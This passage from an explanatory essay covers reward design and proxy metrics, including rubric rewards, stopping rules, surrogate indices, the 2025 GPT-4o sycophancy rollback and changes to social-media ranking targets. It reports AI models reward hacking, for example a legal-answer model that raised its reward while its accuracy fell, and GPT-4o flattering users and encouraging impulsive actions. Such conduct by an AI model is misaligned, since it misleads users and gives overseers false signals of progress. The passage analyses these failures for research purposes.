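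Grouping works differently because a criterion counts only if the model also meets the others in its group. Suppose three criteria of equal weight form one group, and the model meets each of the first two 20% of the time, independently. Learning to meet the third then adds only 4% of the group's weight to the score on average. If the model meets each of the first two 90% of the time, learning the third adds 81%. The model therefore gains more from completing a group it nearly meets than from meeting easy criteria across several groups.

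No version brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Groups of criteria that gave partial credit did about as well as strict ones, so the benefit seems to come from no longer scoring each criterion alone. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose in creative and other writing, and the paper does not explain why. A language model gave all of these scores, so they are only indirect evidence of what a doctor would think.

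The failure clauses come closest to a test of whether an added term stops a particular trick. Each clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's credit. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points under the weighted sum but lowered it by 5.8 under the rewritten groups. However, removing the failure clauses reduced appropriateness only from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between training runs. Naming a fault removed the reward for committing it, but had little clear effect on the answers as a whole.

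A larger weight can also fail to make a model put the important goal first. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, report that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often pursues the easy one regardless of the weights. They recommend paying for the easy goal only when the hard one has passed a threshold:

easy reward = its usual value if hard reward ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Rewarding a secondary goal only when the priority goal is met is close to ranking the goals in a strict order with a margin. In a maths task that also rewards short answers, for example, a model would earn nothing for brevity unless its answer was correct. Liu and colleagues report that this method improved performance on the priority goal more than raising that goal's weight did.

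A common training method adds up the rewards for each answer in a batch and then standardises the totals, which can hide how many tests an answer passed. If two answers face two pass-or-fail tests and one answer fails both, the other's standardised score is 0.71 whether it passes one test or two. Standardising each test's rewards before adding them gives 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two. On a set of competition maths problems, this change raised the accuracy of two models by up to 6.3% and 2.3%, and more of their answers stayed short.

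An added reward can weaken existing ones, as OpenAI believed happened with GPT-4o in 2025. A developer who adds a reward therefore has to check whether the system still meets the old goals as well as the new one.

### Changing the criteria during training

Another approach is to keep the model from relying on any one criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of the grading checklist at every training step. Without dropout, the training judge's score for an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The best scores during training hardly changed, so the method mainly slowed the decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from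 its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

Duplicate criteria weaken this protection. If a checklist states the same requirement three times and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria as a group. They also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separate good answers from bad ones, but this did worse than leaving the weights alone. They suspect that it concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

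Leaving criteria out of some training steps resembles Manheim's suggestion of random weights, but the forest company should be careful about copying this method. A language model goes through hundreds of training steps, so a criterion missing from one step returns in another. But if the company left out the habitat limit for one planting season, the system could destroy a breeding ground that season.

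Before rubrics became common, researchers tried to protect training by combining several reward models. Neth cites Coste and colleagues (2023) as an example of using a set of proxies and making sure to do well on all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The worst-score rule, which uses the lowest score any of the models gives, shows one limit. If one model overrates a bad answer, another may score it lower, but if all of them overrate long answers, even the lowest score will be too high.

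### Leaving a concern to a review board

The remaining option is the review board that Schiff and colleagues suggest for species diversity. A board can judge plots as they come up, without the rule for every plot that a formula needs in advance. It can also take into account that losing the same area of habitat matters more in some places than in others.

A board can also use information that people don't want to put in a database. As with the medical rubrics, a list of things to include is easier to write than a list of everything that could go wrong.

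Keeping an indicator such as a biodiversity index out of the score also stops the system from searching for plots where the index overstates biodiversity. The system will still sacrifice wildlife wherever wildlife competes with carbon for land, so the board needs the power to reject a plan.

A board that sees only the plans with the most carbon can't do much to correct the ranking, so the company should show it plans that differ in substance. The system can find them by maximising carbon repeatedly, raising the minimum for habitat each time. In the four-site example, minimums of −1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 produce all five Pareto-optimal plans. Varying the weight instead would produce only three, and the board would never see B and C. With 40 sites and money to plant 20, there are about 138 billion combinations, so the board would still depend on the system to narrow them down.

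A board makes trade-offs too, but it may not say what they are, and its decisions may depend on who came to the meeting. The company should ask for written reasons. If the board rejects every plan that takes more than a fifth of a village's pasture, for example, the company can ask whether the board wants that limit as a constraint. The board could then spend its time on cases that no simple rule covers.

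The company should also limit how often it can resubmit a rejected plan with small changes. If the board has a 5% chance of missing a serious fault each time, independently, a faulty plan submitted 20 times has a 64% chance of being approved. The system would then be optimising for plans whose faults the board misses, even though the board isn't part of its formula.

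## Testing a new target and keeping it under review

Suppose the forest company keeps carbon as its target and adds limits on lost bird habitat and lost grazing. The new formula may seem better, but so did the old one when the company adopted it. The company needs to test the new formula in real valleys before the system uses it everywhere.

### From replay to release

The easiest test is a replay, in which the company runs the new formula on decisions it has already made. Suppose the old formula chose 40 plots over three seasons, and the new one would have kept 33 of them and replaced the other seven. The company knows what happened on the seven dropped plots, and if herders or hunters objected to five of them, the change looks promising. But nobody planted the seven replacement plots, so the replay can't show how they would have turned out. An online service has the same problem, because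 its records contain no reactions to videos it never showed.

The next step is a small randomised test. The company could sort 20 valleys into ten similar pairs and toss a coin to decide which valley in each pair gets the new formula. If managers picked the valleys, they might try the new formula where they expected it to work. Online companies call this an A/B test and usually randomise users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It gives the typical length of an A/B test as three days to three months.

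That is too short to detect slow effects, so the company should also keep a holdout group, a few valleys that stay on the old formula for years. If the company changes its formula several times, the holdout shows the combined effect of all the changes but not which one caused it. The holdout also leaves some people with the worse system. The company shouldn't use it to justify continuing known, serious harm, so the ban on planting over burial grounds should apply in every valley.

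The company can then release the formula in stages, perhaps to a tenth of the valleys, then a third, then all but the holdout. Each stage should last long enough for the early indicators to respond. The first stage should be especially small if the company couldn't undo any harm, as when trees replace a grassland that won't grow back.

Before the test starts, the company should write down which results would make it go back to the old formula. For example, it could reverse the change if the winter game score falls by at least 15 points more than in the comparison valleys. The company should also set the dates when it will check the results. If the change has no real effect, analysts who check after each fifth of the data and stop at the first result that is significant at the 5% level will get a false alarm about 14% of the time.

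### How many people a test needs

Suppose a video service wants to know whether a new target raises the share of satisfied users from 60% to 61%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of survey answers it needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

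The values 1.96 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.61, the formula gives about 38,000 answers per group. If only 2% of users answer the survey, the service has to ask about 1.9 million users in each group. Detecting a rise of five points would take only about 1,500 answers per group, which means asking about 75,000 users in each. A larger survey does not reduce bias, such as when satisfied users are more likely to respond.

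The forest company can only run a small survey. With 60 hunting households near the planting and 60 elsewhere, and a starting level of 78%, a simple comparison would reliably detect only falls of about 24 points or more. Finding "no significant harm" would therefore be weak evidence that the new formula is safe, so the company has good reason to stop planting at its 15-point threshold without waiting for statistical proof.

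### When a good correlation points the wrong way

Companies prefer to judge a change by what people do in the first week, partly because every user produces clicks and viewing hours while few answer surveys. But a quick indicator can correlate strongly with a slow outcome and still mispredict how a change will affect it. In an invented example, a video service with equal numbers of busy users and users with plenty of free time tests a feature that plays the next video automatically.

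| Users | Weekly hours before | Still subscribed a year later | Weekly hours with autoplay | Still subscribed a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free time | 10 | 90% | 11 | 85% |
| Busy | 2 | 50% | 3 | 45% |
| Average | 6 | 70% | 7 | 65% |

In the old data, retention is five percentage points higher for each extra hour of viewing. An analyst who relied on this would expect autoplay to raise retention to 75%, but retention falls to 65%. Free time makes people watch more and makes them more likely to stay, while the extra viewing itself makes them more likely to leave. The correlation between hours and retention is just as strong after autoplay is introduced, so checking it again would not reveal the mistake.

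Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a hidden common cause, like free time here, can produce it. In a real case, the search engine Bing deliberately made its results less relevant as an experiment. People put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like greater engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

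The experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Microsoft team that found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But they also say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies tend to end clearly bad experiments early, so fewer harmful changes get a long test. The exceptions they list include changes to content quality signals, which a company might add when its engagement target proves incomplete. The general record is therefore less reassuring for a change of target than for an ordinary product change.

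### Building a better early indicator

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measurements into a prediction of the slow outcome, called a surrogate index. Suppose records from old plantations suggest this rule, with every figure in percent:

canopy after 20 years = 10 + 0.5 × seedlings alive after two years + 0.3 × share of native trees

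If a new planting method raises survival from 60% to 72% but cuts the native share from 50% to 40%, the index predicts a net canopy gain of three percentage points, because the higher survival adds six and the lower native share subtracts three.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the method. It requires a sound experiment and early measurements that capture every way the change being tested affects the outcome. The rule above would fail if the change also compacted the soil and stunted the trees years later. The link between early measurements and outcome must also be the same in the old records as in the new experiment, so a rule from wet valleys may not work in dry ones.

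The main published test, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), compared the index with two-month results at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant, but always predicting "no effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time. Of the changes that the index would have approved, 79% also passed at two months, but it would have approved only 65% of all the changes that passed. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index gave estimates after the first month that were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice.

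A different approach is to learn from a company's past experiments which early indicator to trust. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, score an indicator by how well its measured effect in a test tracks the true long-term effect:

quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here r is the correlation across experiments between the true effects on the indicator and on the long-term outcome. Noise is the variance due to chance within one test, and signal is how much the true effects on the indicator vary between experiments. Noise shrinks as the test grows, so the best indicator depends on the size of the test. The figures below are invented.

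| Indicator | r | Noise ÷ signal, small test | Quality, small test | Noise ÷ signal, test 16 times larger | Quality, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | 0.8 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

The service should rely on clicks in the small test and on the survey in the larger one. When there are several indicators, the method finds the weighted average of them that has the highest quality for a given test size.

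Estimating r is hard because chance differences between groups can affect both measures. If one group happens to contain more keen users, its clicks and later visits will both be higher, and the two will seem to go together. In a simulated example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but shared noise would raise the correlation between the measured effects to about 0.53. Their method estimates the noise and removes it. It assumes that the true effects in past and future experiments come from the same distribution, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption. On 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system, their combined indicator was a modest improvement, with a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single indicator.

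Google researchers and a co-author treated the same problem as a trade-off in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023). They measured how often each of 70 indicators changed significantly in an experiment, and how well the changes matched the long-term effect on daily active users. The indicators that changed significantly most often tended to match it worst. Their method searches for weighted averages of indicators that are Pareto-optimal on these two qualities, and people then choose one. It assumes that the effects of past and future experiments come from a common distribution.

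The researchers built their indicator on about 300 experiments and checked it on more than 500 later ones. It gave a significant result 8.5 times as often as the early count of active users. When the long-term count changed significantly, the new indicator detected this 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the early count. It never showed a change in the wrong direction in these experiments, and did so less than 1% of the time in other analyses. But "long-term" meant the last week of a 30-day experiment, so the result is not evidence about harms that take a year to appear. The number of active users is also only a proxy for whether the service benefits people.

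An elaborate index is often unnecessary. According to Sigerson and colleagues, an early reading of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on, and managers distrust an index when nobody can explain why it changed. The participants also preferred to learn from experiments rather than from ordinary records. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from ordinary records often missed the true effect and sometimes had the wrong sign. The forest company has no 20-year experiments, so it has to start with data from old plantations, where good soil may have raised both early survival and later canopy. Its holdout valleys would eventually provide better evidence.

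### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated model within days. It published two accounts of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like its answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

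Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the experts who try out each model by talking to it said that it "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them whatever the merits. OpenAI had discussed this risk and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Fortune reported that the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, already had a rule against flattering users.

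OpenAI chose to release the new model because its figures were good, despite a few people's unease. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

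OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account adds that the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because they used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will probably do well on a test that measures exactly that. The experts' comments were evidence from another source, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to them.

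### What OpenAI changed, and what later measurements show

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even if the only evidence was human judgement and the A/B test results were good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. The company still tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. That indicator has a weakness, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot for comfort also returns every day. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced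 further tests, including one for emotional reliance.

OpenAI reported less sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, than in earlier models. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. But *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with a reward signal aimed at sycophancy. If that signal resembles the test, the score could improve more than the behaviour does, so measurements by outsiders are useful.

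Outside researchers have found that sycophancy takes several forms. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) surveys tests of whether a model repeats a user's mistakes, gives way under repeated pressure, or flatters the user's self-image. It cites a study of personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. A model could improve on one of these tests but not on the others. *SPINE* (2026) measures how models respond when a user keeps pushing over several turns, which a single-question test would miss.

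A fault that has been fixed can return when the developer changes the target. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper on how training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who decides to reward warmth should therefore repeat the sycophancy tests, even if the previous model passed them.

Tests before release have limits too. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes using them to predict how often a model will break its rules in real use. It says the method could predict very large increases, but people's use of the model changes over time and the full range of situations is hard to reconstruct. The company still has to monitor the model after release to catch smaller problems.

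### Reviewing the target

How often to review a target depends mainly on how fast the system changes things, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Zito and colleagues recalculate the weights in their indicator every five to six months and check it against a holdout group that has received none of the changes approved using the indicator. The forest company chooses plots once a year, so it could review the winter game and grazing figures before each choice. It could use the two-yearly review in its indicator records to check whether the indicators themselves still make sense.

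The company should separate proposing a change from approving it. Anyone, including a hunter, could propose one, and the engineers could test it on past decisions. The review board and the local governments that buy the system could then approve it. Managers whose pay depends on the score should not make the final decision. In an emergency, the head of site selection should be able to stop planting without the board's agreement, but should need it to restart. A dated record of each change, with the reasons and the expected effect, would let a later team see which predictions came true.

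Gaming often shows up as a gap between the indicator and a separate measurement of the same concern. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes this in a language model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, so anyone judging by appearance would have thought the model was improving.

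For the forest company, a similar warning would be a rising game score while the count of deer carcasses falls. Many results just inside a limit are also suspicious, such as five villages that all report a fall of 13 or 14 points when a fall of 15 would stop planting. An indicator can also fail without anyone cheating. Sigerson and colleagues describe a team that finds a link between activity after seven days and activity after 60 days, then sends people a notification every seven days. The seven-day figure rises, but it is no longer linked to the 60-day figure in the same way.

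The company should retire an indicator as a target if it stops predicting the slow outcome in new tests, if people can easily raise it without helping anyone, or if a better measurement becomes available. It should also consider retiring one that hasn't changed a decision for years, unless the indicator helps prevent something rare and serious. For example, it might keep a limit on planting near burial grounds even if the limit never affects the plan because everyone already respects it. When the company replaces an indicator, it should measure the old and new ones together for at least two seasons, so that it doesn't mistake a change of method for a change in the valley.

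### When to stop optimising

Even a good target can do harm if a system pursues it too far. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a rule for stopping before that happens. They treat the proxy reward and the true reward as two directions in a space of possible behaviour. The angle between them, θ, is 0° if they rank every way of behaving identically, and it grows as they disagree more. Training should stop when:

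proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour < sin θ × largest possible gain per unit of change

While the proxy is still rising steeply, the system is moving in almost the same direction as the proxy, so any true reward within an angle θ of it must be rising too. Once the system reaches a limit on what it can do, it has to change direction to raise the proxy further, and some of those possible true rewards may start to fall. The makers should therefore stop sooner the less they trust the proxy. If the proxy's fastest possible rate of increase is 1, they should stop when the rate drops below 0.17 if they believe θ is at most 10°, below 0.5 if at most 30°, and below 0.87 if at most 60°.

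Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids where a system learns to reach a corner. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With it, this never happened, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising, so it suits cases where avoiding a decline matters more than getting the best result.

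The makers also need an upper limit on the angle. Setting it too high only makes them stop sooner than necessary, but setting it too low removes the guarantee. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it by having experts judge the true reward directly, where that is possible. An incomplete target makes this difficult, because experts can't judge the effect on something they haven't thought of.

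The problem persists with newer training methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same rise and fall across methods and model sizes, sometimes before a model has gone through its training data once. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes a more practical rule, which is to stop training when scores on separate tests of the model's performance get worse. In simulations, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimising, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point, or when the training loss levelled off, was much worse at distinguishing overoptimising runs from healthy ones. The researchers had not yet tried the rule on real training records. It also depends on having the right tests, and in April 2025 OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy.

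The forest company can use a rough version of Karwowski and colleagues' idea without measuring any angles. Suppose experienced foresters propose 30 plots, and the system offers to replace them one at a time, starting with the swaps that add the most carbon. The first ten swaps add 20 tonnes per hectare each, the next ten add 8, and the last ten add 2. If the company stops after 20 swaps, it gives up little carbon and keeps ten plots that the foresters may have chosen for reasons missing from the formula.

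## How Facebook and YouTube changed their ranking targets

During the 2010s, YouTube and Facebook both changed what their recommendation systems optimise because people inside each company thought the old target left something out. Neither company had published a full account, so *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reconstructs both cases from blog posts, interviews, technical papers and an investor call. Most of this evidence is what the companies chose to say about themselves. Jonathan Stray also wrote the Partnership on AI post.

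### YouTube moves from views to watch time

In 2011 a team at YouTube was building the system that suggests what to watch next, which had great potential to raise the number of videos people viewed. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive, thought that raising views was the wrong goal and emailed the company's leaders under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". A one-minute video and a ten-minute video each count as one view, but Goodrow argued that people are happier watching seven minutes of the long video than all of the short one. He said this was true "by definition" and gave no measurement of anyone's happiness.

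From 2012 to 2016, YouTube pursued its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. Its engineers looked for changes that added as little as 0.2% to watch time, and in 2016 alone they found about 150 small improvements. If each had added 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by about 35%.

Google later acknowledged that people who watch longer are not necessarily having a good experience. Stray points to research on television, which found that people with poor control over their habits watch more than they think is good for them and have lower well-being. A system that maximises watch time counts those extra hours as success.

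During the same years, YouTube made at least one decision that went against its target. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" with a picture of a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by half a percent, and if YouTube had judged the policy then, it would have seen only the loss. According to Goodrow, watch time was higher than before after three months because people had looked for more satisfying videos. He gives no comparison figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the policy.

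### YouTube adds satisfaction surveys

From about 2015, YouTube asked users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations and used their answers to adjust the system. In a 2019 technical paper, its engineers described a system that kept engagement objectives, such as clicks and how much people engaged with a recommended video, and added satisfaction objectives, such as likes and ratings.

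A like is a fairly weak measure of satisfaction, since someone can like a video and later regret the time spent watching. As with habitat in the forest example, a small weight on satisfaction could leave most recommendations unchanged. As of 2020, YouTube had not said exactly what its satisfaction and "responsibility" metrics were, or how well they worked.

### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

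Facebook changed its target more often than YouTube did. The table follows the history in *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* (Metzler and Garcia, 2023).

| Period | Main target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early years | Clicks, likes, comments and total time on Facebook | Users and companies learned to game the system with clickbait |
| From 2015 | Time spent reading or watching content | More passive use, more professional content and less sharing of people's own posts |
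| From 2018 | "Meaningful social interactions" | The posts with the most comments also made people the angriest |

Facebook justified the 2018 change with research on well-being. In December 2017, two of its researchers wrote that exchanging messages and comments with friends can be good for people, while passively scrolling may make them feel worse. The next month, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions.

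To measure these, Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, on Facebook or elsewhere. It couldn't survey everyone about every post, so it built a model to predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends, and ranked those higher.

Facebook was therefore using a proxy for a proxy. Its broader concern was well-being, but the panel measured interactions that people called meaningful, and the ranking relied on predictions of what people would do. Two cousins arguing furiously about an election may exchange 40 comments, whether or not either would call the conversation meaningful.

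The weights made this worse because Facebook counted emotional reactions, such as the angry face, more heavily than likes. According to Metzler and Garcia, an angry reaction had five times the weight of a like in 2018. Suppose the system predicts that one post will get 100 likes and another will get 20 likes and 30 angry reactions. If a like counts as one point, the first post scores 100 and the second scores 170. Metzler and Garcia write that this weighting may have favoured toxic and low-quality news. Facebook gradually reduced the angry reaction's weight in response to complaints, and set it to zero in 2020. With that weight, the second post would score 20.

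Van der Maden and colleagues point out that the Facebook Files, a 2021 series of press reports on Facebook's internal research, showed that many aspects of the company's services still harmed users' well-being. By then, Facebook had stopped counting angry reactions. But harm that continued after 2018 is not evidence that the new target caused it, because the old target may have been just as harmful.

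Some of the harm may have little to do with ranking, so a better ranking target might not prevent it. Metzler and Garcia describe a study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006, before the site used recommendation algorithms. Access to the site had a moderate effect on depression and a small one on anxiety, and the study found signs that people were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

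### What the companies left out

Stray mainly criticizes both companies for not publishing an evaluation. Facebook presumably increased the number of interactions that people called meaningful, but it didn't say by how much, or whether this made anyone more satisfied with life. He also found no record that either company had consulted users about which indicator to adopt. Facebook's panel helped measure meaningful interactions after the company had decided to target them.

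Both companies also measured outcomes for individuals. Stray argues that the well-being of a community is more than the sum of its members' satisfaction. For example, everyone in a town might enjoy a feed that shows only their own side of a dispute, even as it makes the dispute harder to settle. He doesn't think giving users more control would solve this, because most people keep the default settings and choices that are good for each person can still be bad for the community.

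He proposes that a company identify the community it affects and involve its members, then choose an indicator with them, use it to judge managers as well as software, and keep checking the results. Judging managers too matters because the best remedy may not be a change to the formula. A product team that has to improve well-being could replace a personalised feed with a list of recent posts, which no ranking algorithm would do by itself.

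Stray's example of involving people comes from a much smaller organisation, a non-profit that delivers donated food. Researchers worked with it to help drivers, charities and others build models of how they would trade off factors such as travel time and neighbourhood poverty. For each donation, the models rank the possible deliveries, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Stray leaves open how a company with a billion users could do the same.

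### What people say they want to see

Asking users what they want to see is one way to broaden a target. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared users' answers with the posts Twitter's system chose. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply or spend at least two minutes on a post.

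In February 2023 the researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users: the ten that Twitter's system ranked highest and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated each post without knowing which set it came from. The table gives the difference between Twitter's selection and the recent posts, in standard deviations.

| What users rated | Difference |
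|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side (political posts) | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side (political posts) | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see posts like this (political posts) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, but they preferred the recent posts when the posts were political. Twitter's tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service, so the company had increased the time people spent there by showing them political posts they valued less.

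Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same posts, about 20 for each user, by whether the user wanted to see more like them. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's selection. Hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. The simulated feed also showed fewer posts from people on the other side, which was part of what made it more pleasant.

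When several posts had the same rating, the researchers put the less hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. This small change to the rule greatly reduced hostile content without adding more posts from the reader's own side.

Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show how it would have affected people's behaviour. Twitter had also chosen about half of the available posts for engagement. With a larger pool, the system might have found civil posts from the other side that users would have welcomed.

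### Changing real feeds

Other researchers have changed people's real feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or hostility to the other party. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down in some people's feeds and adding more of them to other people's, while leaving the control groups' feeds unchanged.

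People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people read, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions.

The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 preprint found no statistically significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with the less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

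Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger and longer experiment, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They tested five ranking systems, three of them chosen through a competition, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 American users over six months around the 2024 presidential election. Their polarisation index combined users' feelings about the two parties with how comfortable they were being friends with supporters of the other party.

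| Ranking system | What it changed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, but not significantly |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | Lower, but not significantly |
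| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Lower, but not significantly |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five systems, polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. In the United States, this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the reduction is equal to about two and a half years of growth.

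The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and found significant changes in only three: polarisation, time spent and users' experience of the platforms. With ten outcomes, one can easily reach significance by chance, and polarisation only just passed the usual 5% threshold. But the effect on polarisation, though small, is probably real, because all five systems moved it in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size.

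The narrower gap is also less clearly good than it sounds, because part of the change came from people feeling colder towards their own party. Whether that is progress depends on what one wants from politics. Stray had warned in 2020 that a measure of polarisation can fall simply because people with minority views have stopped speaking up. Here, trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which is some evidence of a wider improvement, but mental health, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence didn't change.

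The researchers designed Add News to make people better informed, but it had no significant effect on their knowledge of the news. It reduced polarisation instead. A company that targeted the share of credible news in its feed, assuming that knowledge would follow, would have seen success on its dashboard without a significant gain in users' knowledge.

Each day, people spent 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They rated their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline, perhaps because they inserted posts from accounts people didn't follow.

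The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because journalists and politicians would have a reason to post more constructively. They might do so, but they would also have a reason to learn what a classifier counts as constructive, as publishers once learned to write clickbait.

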